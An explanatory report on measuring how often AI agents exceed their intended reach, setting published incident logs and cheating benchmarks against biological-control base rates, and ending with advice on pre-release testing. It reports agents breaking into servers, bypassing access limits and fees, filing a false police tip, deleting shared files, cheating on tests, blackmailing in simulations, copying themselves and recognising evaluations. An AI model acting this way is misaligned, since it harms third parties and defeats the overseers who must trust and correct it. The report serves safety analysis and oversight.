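Published rates range from fewer than one in 10,000 of a model's outputs to 96% of test scenarios. Much of that spread comes from differences in the situations researchers put the agents in and the denominators they use. Rates for ordinary use are scarce because people who report failures rarely know how many other runs went well.

### What counts as exceeding reach for an AI agent

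An AI agent exceeds its intended reach when it acts outside the scope, permissions or systems that its user or developer intended. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly calls actions "unsanctioned" if they went beyond the intended scope of the evaluation.

In a test described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in a file store that several programming teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

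Plain errors and deliberate misuse need to be counted separately from cases where an agent goes beyond what it was asked to do. An agent that adds up a column wrongly in the spreadsheet it was asked to edit has made an error but stayed within its task. In deliberate misuse, a person supplies the harmful aim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people trying to use Claude for cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance.

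Researchers more often measure reward hacking, which *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) defines as cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Reward hacking only partly overlaps with exceeding reach. An agent that breaks into the grading system to read the answers has done both, while one that writes code that does nothing but pass the visible tests has cheated without leaving its permitted files. Anthropic uses a still narrower term, agentic misalignment, for a model that pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions. An agent can exceed its reach without such a motive, just by trying too hard to finish.

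### What Anthropic found in its own logs

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a report on things Claude had done on real websites and servers during tests and internal work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
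- working around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages

Most cases came from a review of transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did in each run. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the review began in July with cybersecurity tests in which internet access was supposed to be off, then widened to other runs in which Claude could have gone online. Reviewers first looked for incidents as severe as several break-ins that Anthropic had already disclosed, found none, and then looked for milder cases. In October, they still had a much larger pool of lower-risk transcripts to scan.

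Anthropic did not publish the number of cases, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected, so nobody can calculate a rate from the report. The "4" in Rijo's headline is the number of categories.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several cases. Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis but could not reach it. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file on request, used it to copy the script's own code, and found a flaw in that code that let it run commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map. During a researcher's statistics project, the same model took a token from a state agency's public dashboard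 and queried a database without paying the fee.

Some of the websites belonged to federal agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged the real-world impact minimal. To its knowledge, no case involved customer data.

The case that drew the most attention was a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, with a form for tips. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, the model submitted a message claiming to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

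The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator. Anthropic found the tip in its logs 72 days later, on September 28. It told the police nine or ten days after that, on October 7 or 8 (accounts differ). The police had not known about the tip until then, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

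This case is hard to classify. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy things, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms. Whether the model broke its instructions depends on whether a false tip counts as destructive. It clearly went beyond what anyone at Anthropic intended, so a count based on intentions would include the case, but one based on written rules might not.

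Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone. It describes most of the other behaviours as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some public tests offline and stopped running others, began moving its internal agents onto centrally managed systems with stronger containment, and said it was modifying Claude's training. It also built tools that blocked every case in the report when it tried them, but this is a weak test because the engineers already knew about those cases and future ones may differ.

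An earlier safeguard had a gap of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into types, which stops a run when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets online. The run that produced the police tip met neither condition, because it was online by design and filling in a form is not aggressive probing.

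### Four break-ins and 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four of the company's more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In all four, the model was attempting a hacking exercise built by the same outside partner. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection live.

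A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. A filter for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

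The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

| Runs counted | Incidents | Rate |
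|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's widest search | 4 of 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
| Transcripts with signs of internet access | 4 of 9.2 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Transcripts in Anthropic's first scan | 3 of 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| AISI's runs of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |

The first three rows describe essentially the same events. The rate looks tiny because it is calculated by counting millions of transcripts in which the model had no chance to break into anything. The AISI figure is the closest to a rate for a model told to hack with a live connection, but it covers one model on one exercise, and its 95% interval is 11% to 35%. AISI's "unsanctioned actions" may also include actions milder than the break-ins in the other rows.

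Other developers have had similar incidents. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents took over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board. In July, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's Gemini guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May, and Bot Mutiny notes that Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Counting incidents by company would partly measure which companies search their logs and publish what they find.

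### Rates from standardised tests

In tests, researchers can calculate how often agents go beyond what they were asked to do, because they know how many runs they started. One of the broadest comparisons is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant.

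| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance, but small gaps are weaker evidence of a real difference. If each model had 500 runs, for example, a rate of 0.8% would mean four cheats, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 2.0%, which includes the second-place model's 1.1%.

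Each figure is also an average over the 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. For a customer whose work resembles that one scenario, the 20% figure would be more relevant.

Instructions can change the rate a lot. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% legitimately. They passed by cheating in 15.4% of these runs, which was 37.1% of the passes. Some models looked up published solutions online, and others read the answer from files on the testing system.

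Kouremetis then told the models to solve the exercises legitimately. The strictest version of these instructions also listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. A broader measure that he calls "cheat propensity" fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. The 8.5% is the better estimate of how often agents exceed their intended reach, because by then the agents had explicit limits. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more when told not to.

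Earlier audits found much less cheating. The US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of logs from a hacking benchmark, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis treats these figures as underestimates, though different models, tools and definitions of cheating could explain some of the difference.

Newer models may also do better on containment tests. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) far less often than Mythos 5.

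### Why a rate under temptation is not a rate in ordinary use

Some tests produce very high rates because researchers design them to. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which models had to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they cannot beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack it in 36% of 123 runs. The experiment therefore measured what models do when cheating is the only way to succeed.

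Tests of misconduct at work use more elaborate set-ups. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes one in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant called Atlas on a fictional safety team at Anthropic. Researchers wanted to see what it would do if it believed its employer was hiding a serious risk. They gave it access to staff messages and research files, told it to "do the right thing, even when it's hard", and led it to conflicting safety results. Atlas raised the matter with the team and then emailed the chief executive. In other office simulations in 2025, Claude Opus 4 faced replacement or conflicting goals. The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail attempts and other misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios tested.

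A short formula shows what such rates leave out. Let s be the share of ordinary runs that contain a comparable temptation, t the rate at which the agent exceeds its reach when tempted, and u the rate in all other runs. The overall rate is

s × t + (1 − s) × u

In an invented example, t is 40% and u is one in 100,000. If one run in 2,000 contains the temptation, the overall rate is about 0.02%. If one run in 50 does, the rate is about 0.8%, roughly 40 times higher. The test measures only t. Finding s requires studying what people ask agents to do and what the agents run into along the way.

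Even t may be wrong for real use, because the details of a scenario matter and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Ordinary work can also contain temptations that no tester thought of, which would make the test results too reassuring.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, reports figures from both testing and monitoring. The rate of destructive behaviour was 18% to 25% in a coding test where researchers had already written the start of the model's response. Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. The ratio between these figures means little, because they measure different behaviours and monitoring can miss cases, but the test rate is still a poor basis for predicting the monitoring rate.

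Anthropic argues that the behaviour in its four break-ins is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack, so it expects s in the formula to be small. That is reasonable for break-ins of that severity. It is less convincing for milder cases, because a blocked route in an ordinary task was enough to cause them. Mythos Preview ran commands on the university's server while trying to do a scientific analysis, and Mythos 5 avoided the agency's fee during a statistics project. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited one of the break-in transcripts to make it clearer that the targets were real.

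### Reports from real use

Incident collections cover real use better than tests do, but they don't count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers complaints about AI agents from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier labels each complaint, and nobody has verified the events. Of the 3,607 published reports, about 43% involve overeagerness, 17% destructive actions and 7% unauthorised access, and a report can have more than one label.

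The classifier rated 41% of the reports as causing no real damage, 38% as minor, 17% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Severe cases are probably a smaller share of all failures than of these complaints, because a programmer who loses a database is more likely to post about it than one whose agent edited an extra file. The number of reports also depends on how many people use agents and how many of them post, so it could rise while the failure rate per run falls.

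The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that covers AI hazards as well as incidents. One entry, *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), describes blackmail and cheating by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in simulations, with no real-world harm. Including it makes sense in a list of hazards, but anyone who counts entries as failures in use would be mixing laboratory results with real events.

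| Source | What it counts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Hacking in the Wild | Public complaints about agents | All complaints collected |
| OECD | Incidents and hazards, including laboratory findings | Nothing |
| Anthropic, October report | Cases found in its own transcripts | Nothing published |
| *Reckless Agentic Behavior* | Problems that monitoring found | Outputs monitored |
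| Gray Swan | Test runs with cheating | All test runs, averaged by scenario |

Developers are best placed to measure how often agents go beyond what they were asked to do in ordinary use, because their records include the uneventful runs. They would also have to check a random sample of the runs their monitors did not flag, or the measured rate would leave out whatever the monitors miss.

### How a small rate becomes many events

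A rate that looks negligible to one user can produce regular incidents for a developer. If each of N runs has a probability p of the agent exceeding its intended reach, the expected number of incidents is N × p. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for spotting a surviving larva in a host-specificity test.

As an invented example, suppose the chance p of an event in any one run is one in 10,000, and a developer's customers start five million runs a day. The expected number of events is then 500 a day, or about 180,000 a year. If one event in 100 does serious damage, about five a day would be serious. Yet a small team that completes 200 runs has only a 2% chance of seeing an event, so nearly every such team could truthfully say that its agents had never caused trouble.

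| Rate per run | Events in 200 runs | Events in 5 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1.6 | 40,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0002 | 5 |

The monitoring figure for Mythos Preview is a share of completions, so the share of runs affected could be much higher. A completion is a single output from the model, and one run can include many. If each completion had a 0.01% chance of circumventing a restriction and a run had 100 completions, the chance per run would be 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%. At five million runs a day, about 50,000 would be affected, compared with 500 if the 0.01% applied to whole runs. The true number would be lower if the rate per completion is well under 0.01%, or if the circumventions cluster in a few runs.

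Clustering becomes more likely when agents work together. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models, and found that seeing a teammate cheat was often enough to make an agent cheat too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. At those rates, about five agents in a network would cheat if none had a cheating neighbour, and about 113 would if they all did.

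Even after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it cheated. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat 70% of the time on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents who had seen no earlier work. Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which may have encouraged cheating, so these percentages will not carry over directly to an office. But a rate measured on agents working alone is likely to be too low for agents that share their work. A developer with large teams of such agents can expect some days with no incidents and others with hundreds.

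## Can rates from biological control be applied to AI agents?

The biological rates should carry very little weight in an estimate of how often AI agents will exceed their intended reach. Some patterns in the biological record are more likely to apply to AI agents than the rates themselves.

### The reference class problem

Suppose someone applies to release a rust fungus against a weed. Worldwide, 13.1% of agents used against weeds attacked other plants. But Hinz and colleagues found that only one of 29 fungi did so (3.4%), and that the rate was 9.9% among agents first released between 1991 and 2008. Among agents that established, the rate was about 18.5%. All four rates are reasonable starting points for estimating the risk from the new fungus, but the highest is more than five times the lowest.

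A reference class is the group of past cases used to estimate a base rate. The reference class problem is that every new case belongs to many such groups with different rates, so someone has to choose one. The problem arises when probability is defined as a frequency, since a frequency always belongs to some group. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also arises under other definitions. For example, someone who treats probability as a reasonable degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the case to take into account.

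Choosing a narrower class helps only while enough cases remain. Twenty-nine fungi are already too few for a firm rate, and each further detail leaves fewer. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, discusses the same difficulty in medicine and thinks the real problem is deciding which considerations count. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, argue that the problem eases for people who make many predictions at once, but that statistics can't solve it for a single case. Regulators of weed agents can use hundreds of past releases to check whether a class predicts well, but nobody has a similar record of checked predictions about software based on insect rates.

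Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, shows how much the choice of reference class can matter for AI. The paper estimates the probability of human extinction by 2070 caused by AI that surpasses human abilities, a far more extreme outcome than an agent exceeding its task. The estimate runs from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on the reference classes and how one combines them. One class covers what happens to other species when a much more capable one appears, and its inputs include the effect of invasive mammals on island birds. Within that class, the estimates run from zero to 67%. Their weighted arithmetic mean (6.69%) is about 13 times their weighted geometric mean (0.524%), which gives less influence to the largest values.

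Critics call such arguments "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other with its preferred class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. That is a fair reason to list the classes, but choosing among them still requires judgement.

### Earlier comparisons with invasive species

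People have compared AI with biological invasions, mostly without using rates. The blog post *Beware of the AI Cane Toads* (DiscoPosse, 2026) retells Australia's cane toad disaster as a warning. The case shows that a release can go badly wrong, but not how often, because it was chosen for being a disaster.

In *Python Hunting*, Stone and Stone compare abandoned AI-controlled robots with the Burmese pythons that pet owners and breeders probably released in the Florida Everglades. They draw legal rules from the comparison, including licences, tags, kill switches and bounties. These rules make sense wherever something dangerous may remain after its owner stops controlling it and victims may find nobody to sue, even if robots and pythons cause harm at different rates.

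*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. Of these works, only Freitas-Groff's estimates a probability from a record of invasions, and that record covers mammals on islands rather than biological control.

### How AI agents differ from released organisms

Seven differences between AI models and biological agents affect whether we should expect the share of AI models that exceed their intended reach to be higher or lower than the share of biological agents that attacked non-target species.

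| Feature | AI rate compared with the biological rate |
|---|---|
| Self-reproduction | Lower, for now |
| Reversibility | Slightly lower, with less harm |
| Breadth of ability | Higher |
| Speed of change between versions | Unclear |
| Number of copies | Higher |
| Human redirection | Unclear |
| Response to being tested | Probably higher |

A beetle that survives its release reproduces, so one shipment can lead to decades of encounters with plants that nobody tested. AI agents mostly run only when people or their software start them. How long this will last is disputed. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, warns that imperfect control of copying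 would favour the systems best at escaping that control, much as pesticides favour resistant pests.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that today's AI systems are more like domesticated animals, because people decide which ones to keep and copy. He and Simon Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* that AI reproducing without supervision could be gravely dangerous. Boudry expects this to happen eventually, but thinks the closest precedent is computer viruses, which have spread for decades without causing a true catastrophe. If he is right, beetles are the wrong reference class for self-copying AI. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have a measurable test for when a system has become able to evolve.

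Unlike the cactus moth, an AI agent can also be withdrawn after release, at least if it runs on the developer's own servers. According to *The Next Ecology*, a forum post, the US government suspended access to Claude Fable and Mythos from June 12 to June 30, 2026. But withdrawal does more to limit harm than to lower the rate of overreach, because a model taken offline after its first overstep still counts as one that overstepped. Developers also can't recall a model once they have published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, since anyone may have a copy. Stopping an agent also doesn't restore a file it has deleted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Something Mysterious Is Happening* defines loss of control partly as being unable to return a system to a safe state. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* includes interruptibility among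 ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

An insect's biology limits what it can attack. Three quarters of recorded cases were on plants in the target weed's own family, so testers know where to look first. A general-purpose AI agent can use any website, file or program its tools can reach, and testers have no similar way to decide which tasks to check first. Engineers can restrict an agent's permissions, which isn't possible with an insect, but an agent with few permissions is also less useful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that it is hard to anticipate every condition of use when testing complex models. Its example is a commercial tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal checks but did much worse in hospitals.

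Retests of released insects suggest that their diets stay much the same for decades, so old evidence about a species remains useful. But developers often replace AI models within months. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* argues that approval before release, as used for new drugs, assumes a product that doesn't change, while AI agents adapt after deployment. Even if a model stays fixed, its developer or customers can change its instructions and tools.

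Researchers disagree about whether newer versions of AI agents will be easier or harder to control. Müller and colleagues, as Boudry quotes them, argue that breeders mostly selected animals for traits unrelated to control, while developers select AI for cognitive ability, which narrows the gap in ability that keeps people in charge. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control, and that companies retrain models that misbehave. The chess example is weak because an ordinary chess program can only choose moves. Retraining is a better argument, though it only helps with misbehaviour that someone has noticed. It is therefore unclear whether control will become easier or harder, but any past rate will go out of date sooner because new versions replace old ones quickly.

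The number of copies matters a great deal because each run of an AI model is another chance for it to overstep. A popular model may begin millions of runs a day soon after release, whereas a weed-control agent usually starts as a small founding stock and multiplies only if it does well. Copies of a model also share the same weaknesses, while insects of one species vary.

Users give an AI agent a new aim each time they start it. People can't instruct a weevil to attack a different plant, although they did move the cactus moth to islands where it attacked native cacti. Müller and colleagues point out that even if a company selects for docility, adversaries may select for offensive ability. Boudry answers that the harm then comes from human intentions, which is a good reason to exclude deliberate misuse from the rate at which agents exceed their intended reach. Ordinary users' instructions can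 raise or lower that rate, and both effects appeared in Kouremetis's hacking exercises.

Unlike insects, some AI models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. A cage can distort an insect's behaviour, but not because the insect recognises the test. Müller and colleagues raise a separate problem, that testers can judge complex AI systems only by outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that animal breeders worked this way for thousands of years. Host-specificity tests can also miss rare events, so this limit does not set AI agents apart from insects.

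Boudry also doubts that models deceive people to serve their own goals. He cites the researcher Séb Krier, who argues that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write whatever suits the story. This could make some models look worse in tests than they are in use. Such false alarms don't raise the rate among released models, which rises when unsafe models pass because their problems appear only outside tests.

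### What counts as one case?

The 13.1% rate counts species. The nearest AI equivalent is a model, yet most AI figures count runs.

| Biological control | Nearest AI equivalent | Published rates |
|---|---|---|
| A species | A model | Biology has them; AI has very few |
| A species released in one country | A model set up for one customer's work | Biology has them; AI has very few |
| One insect's life | One run | AI has them, mostly from tests; biology has very few |

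If a model completes a billion independent runs while in service, the chance per run would have to be about one in seven billion for the chance of at least one overstep to be 13.1%. Anthropic's widest search of its own transcripts found about one serious break-in per 120 million runs, and at that rate a billion runs would produce about eight. Nearly every widely used model will therefore overstep at least once, so the share of models that ever do so is close to 100% and is not very informative.

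Counting only models that cheat above a minimum rate would make the share of models more informative, but the result would depend largely on the cut-off chosen. All seven models listed earlier from Gray Swan's cheating test cheated at least once, four did so in more than 5% of runs, and two in more than 50%, so the share of "cheating models" could be 100%, 57% or 29%. The biological record also has an unstated cut-off, because it includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. It would miss an insect chewing one leaf in an empty field, whereas a developer can search its logs for a single event.

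It isn't always clear what counts as one model, either. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who notes that a single AI system may use dozens of models, started on demand for brief tasks. A model with a small update could count as a new case or as more of the old one. The same problem affects Freitas-Groff's estimates from past inventions, which put the chance that a threatening invention causes extinction at between 0.61% and 6.33%, depending partly on whether single inventions or whole categories of invention count as cases.

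### How the weight decides the answer

Suppose that researchers settle these questions and agree on what counts as an overstepping model. In an invented example, five new models enter service and three of them overstep. Someone who starts from the biological record can combine the two sets of evidence with the formula

(w × 0.1313 + k) ÷ (w + n)

Here n is the number of new models, k is the number that overstep, and w is the number of AI cases the biological record counts as. At full weight, w is 457 and the estimate is 63 ÷ 462, or 13.6%. If the record counts as ten cases, it contributes 1.313 oversteps, and the estimate is 4.313 ÷ 15, or 28.8%.

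| Weight given to the biological record | Estimate if 3 of 5 overstep | Estimate if none of 5 overstep |
|---|---|---|
| 457 cases | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| 100 cases | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| 10 cases | 28.8% | 8.8% |
| 2 cases | 46.6% | 3.8% |
| None | 60.0% | 0.0% |

Whether three of the new models overstep or none do barely changes the result at full weight, but changes it a lot at a weight of two. The new evidence is the same throughout each column, so the differences within a column come from the weight alone.

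The weight expresses how closely someone expects the two rates to match. In the standard calculation, which uses a beta distribution, full weight means being 95% sure, before looking at any AI agent, that the AI rate lies between about 10% and 16%. The seven differences don't justify that much confidence. A weight of ten allows a range of about 1% to 39%, which is easier to defend. Freitas-Groff's starting estimate for past inventions has a weight of only one case.

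The new results can also cast doubt on the weight, w. If the true rate were 13.1%, three or more of five models would overstep only about 2% of the time. That result would be a reason to suspect that AI models don't belong in the same class as weed agents, but the formula keeps w fixed whatever the results are.

The weight would slowly matter less as evidence accumulated. If 30 of 50 new models overstepped, the estimate would still be 17.8% at full weight, compared with 52.2% at a weight of ten.

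### Should anyone use the rates?

The best argument for using these rates is that the alternative may be worse. Without a base rate, people may just rely on whichever AI incident was last in the news. Freitas-Groff cites Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who wrote in 1993 that estimates based on similar past cases are much more likely to be realistic than those based on the details of the case at hand. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner likewise report that the best forecasters start from a base rate and adjust it. Biological control has field outcomes for 457 agents, including those that caused no recorded trouble. The situations are also alike in that people test something in limited conditions, then release it into a world with many more.

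However, the 13.1% rate results from causes that have no obvious counterpart in software. It depends on how many relatives of each weed grew near the release sites, which insects regulators approved, and how many botanists were looking. The rate varies between regions even among weed agents, and it could differ far more between insects and software. There is also now evidence from AI agents themselves. Much of it comes from tests and uses awkward denominators, but the rate at which AI agents cheat on office tasks is still more relevant than the rate at which insects feed on non-target plants.

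The case against applying these rates to AI agents is stronger. Kahneman and Lovallo's advice applies to similar past cases, and it is uncertain whether biological control agents are similar enough to AI agents. Starting from a base rate is still sensible, but earlier AI models are a better source for it, even though there are fewer of them. It is hard to defend treating the biological record as more than a few cases' worth of evidence.

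### Patterns that may carry over

A pattern can carry over even when the numbers don't, as long as the same cause is at work in both fields.

One such pattern is that mild cases greatly outnumber severe ones. Most weed-control agents that attacked other plants did little damage, and most public complaints about AI agents involve minor damage or none. But many kinds of accidents follow this pattern, so the biological record adds little reason to expect it in AI agents. We also shouldn't expect the exact proportions to carry over. Severe cases could be more common with AI agents because identical copies share the same flaws, and one serious flaw could affect thousands of users at once.

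The clustering of attacks in particular species has a clearer counterpart in AI. An insect species with a broad diet keeps that diet in every country where people release it, just as a model has the same tendencies whichever customer uses it. This cause of clustering is probably stronger for AI, because copies of a model are more alike than insects of the same species. Cheating rates in Gray Swan's test ranged from under 1% for some models to over 60% for another, which fits this pattern.

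Surprises also tend to come from situations nobody tested. This was true of most unpredicted attacks by agents released against weeds, and Anthropic's safeguards had not covered anything like the false police tip. A short list of tests will leave out most of what an insect or an AI agent can encounter.

Recorded rates in both fields also depend on how thoroughly people look for cases. New Zealand's surveys and Anthropic's later transcript checks both found some that had gone unnoticed.

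The tendency of insects to attack close relatives of their target plant is less likely to apply to AI agents, because it comes from the chemistry that related plants share. AI agents might overstep more often on tasks that resemble their assigned work or use the same tools, but this would need evidence from AI agents themselves.

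## What does the record imply for testing AI agents before deployment?

The biological record supports six practices for testing AI agents, and developers or government testers already follow parts of each. The most useful is to write down what a test predicts and compare it with what happens after release. Biology offers little help with two problems: there is no family tree of tasks to guide the choice of tests, and some models detect when they are being tested.

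### Choose test situations from real use

Most of the unpredicted attacks by weed agents were on plants that nobody had tested. AI testers can reduce the same risk by drawing test situations from what people ask AI systems to do, so the tests depend less on what the testers think of.

OpenAI has tried this with ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

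1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after a message from the user.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
5. After release, count again in real conversations and compare.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. They know of one significant new kind of misbehaviour that appeared in ChatGPT during that period, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Their method would have caught this before release, but the behaviour was fairly common, so the case is only limited evidence that the method would find rarer problems.

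Weed researchers can test a few plants as representatives of their many relatives, but AI tasks have no family tree. An agent may run into a locked database both when analysing a protein and when summarising property records, though the two tasks look unrelated. Deleting an old file is much riskier if a colleague still needs it, even though the task looks the same either way.

Testers could instead group tasks by features that might lead an agent to overstep, such as what it has permission to change, whether something blocks the obvious route, and whether other people depend on the same files. Blocked routes are a sensible place to start, because they preceded much of the behaviour described in Anthropic's October 2026 report. Good behaviour on several tasks is weak evidence about another unless researchers have checked the grouping. They could do this by setting aside some of a group's test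 results and seeing whether the rest predict them.

Sampling past conversations does not require a family tree, but it covers only what people already do. People will make requests of a model with new tools that no earlier conversation contains. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would work after a sudden change of this kind.

### Test the agent under pressure and in ordinary conditions

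The thistle weevil preferred musk thistle but lived on native thistles where it had no choice, so researchers needed to know the full range of plants it could eat as well as its preferences. AI testers likewise need to know an agent's usual behavior as well as what it can do when they push it.

Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, although it sometimes misread detailed instructions. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's ability and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. Similarly, a no-choice test cannot show the limits of an insect's diet if the insect eats every plant on offer.

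Tests under pressure are a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI regularly tests its models on "challenging prompts", which are real messages that drew bad replies from earlier models. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The challenging prompts predicted the direction of change 54% of the time, little better than chance, while the simulated conversations predicted it 92% of the time.

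Pressure tests are still necessary, because a random sample may not include the most dangerous situations. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it. Reaching a 95% chance would take a sample of about 30 million.

The comparison with insects is weakest when a test measures ability, because a hungry insect will usually eat what it can, but a model may fail a task it could have completed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that its models have "stronger covert capabilities than we believe" among the limitations of its case for safety.

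### When a model recognises the test

A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure does not show how often the model was sure of this or behaved differently because of it.

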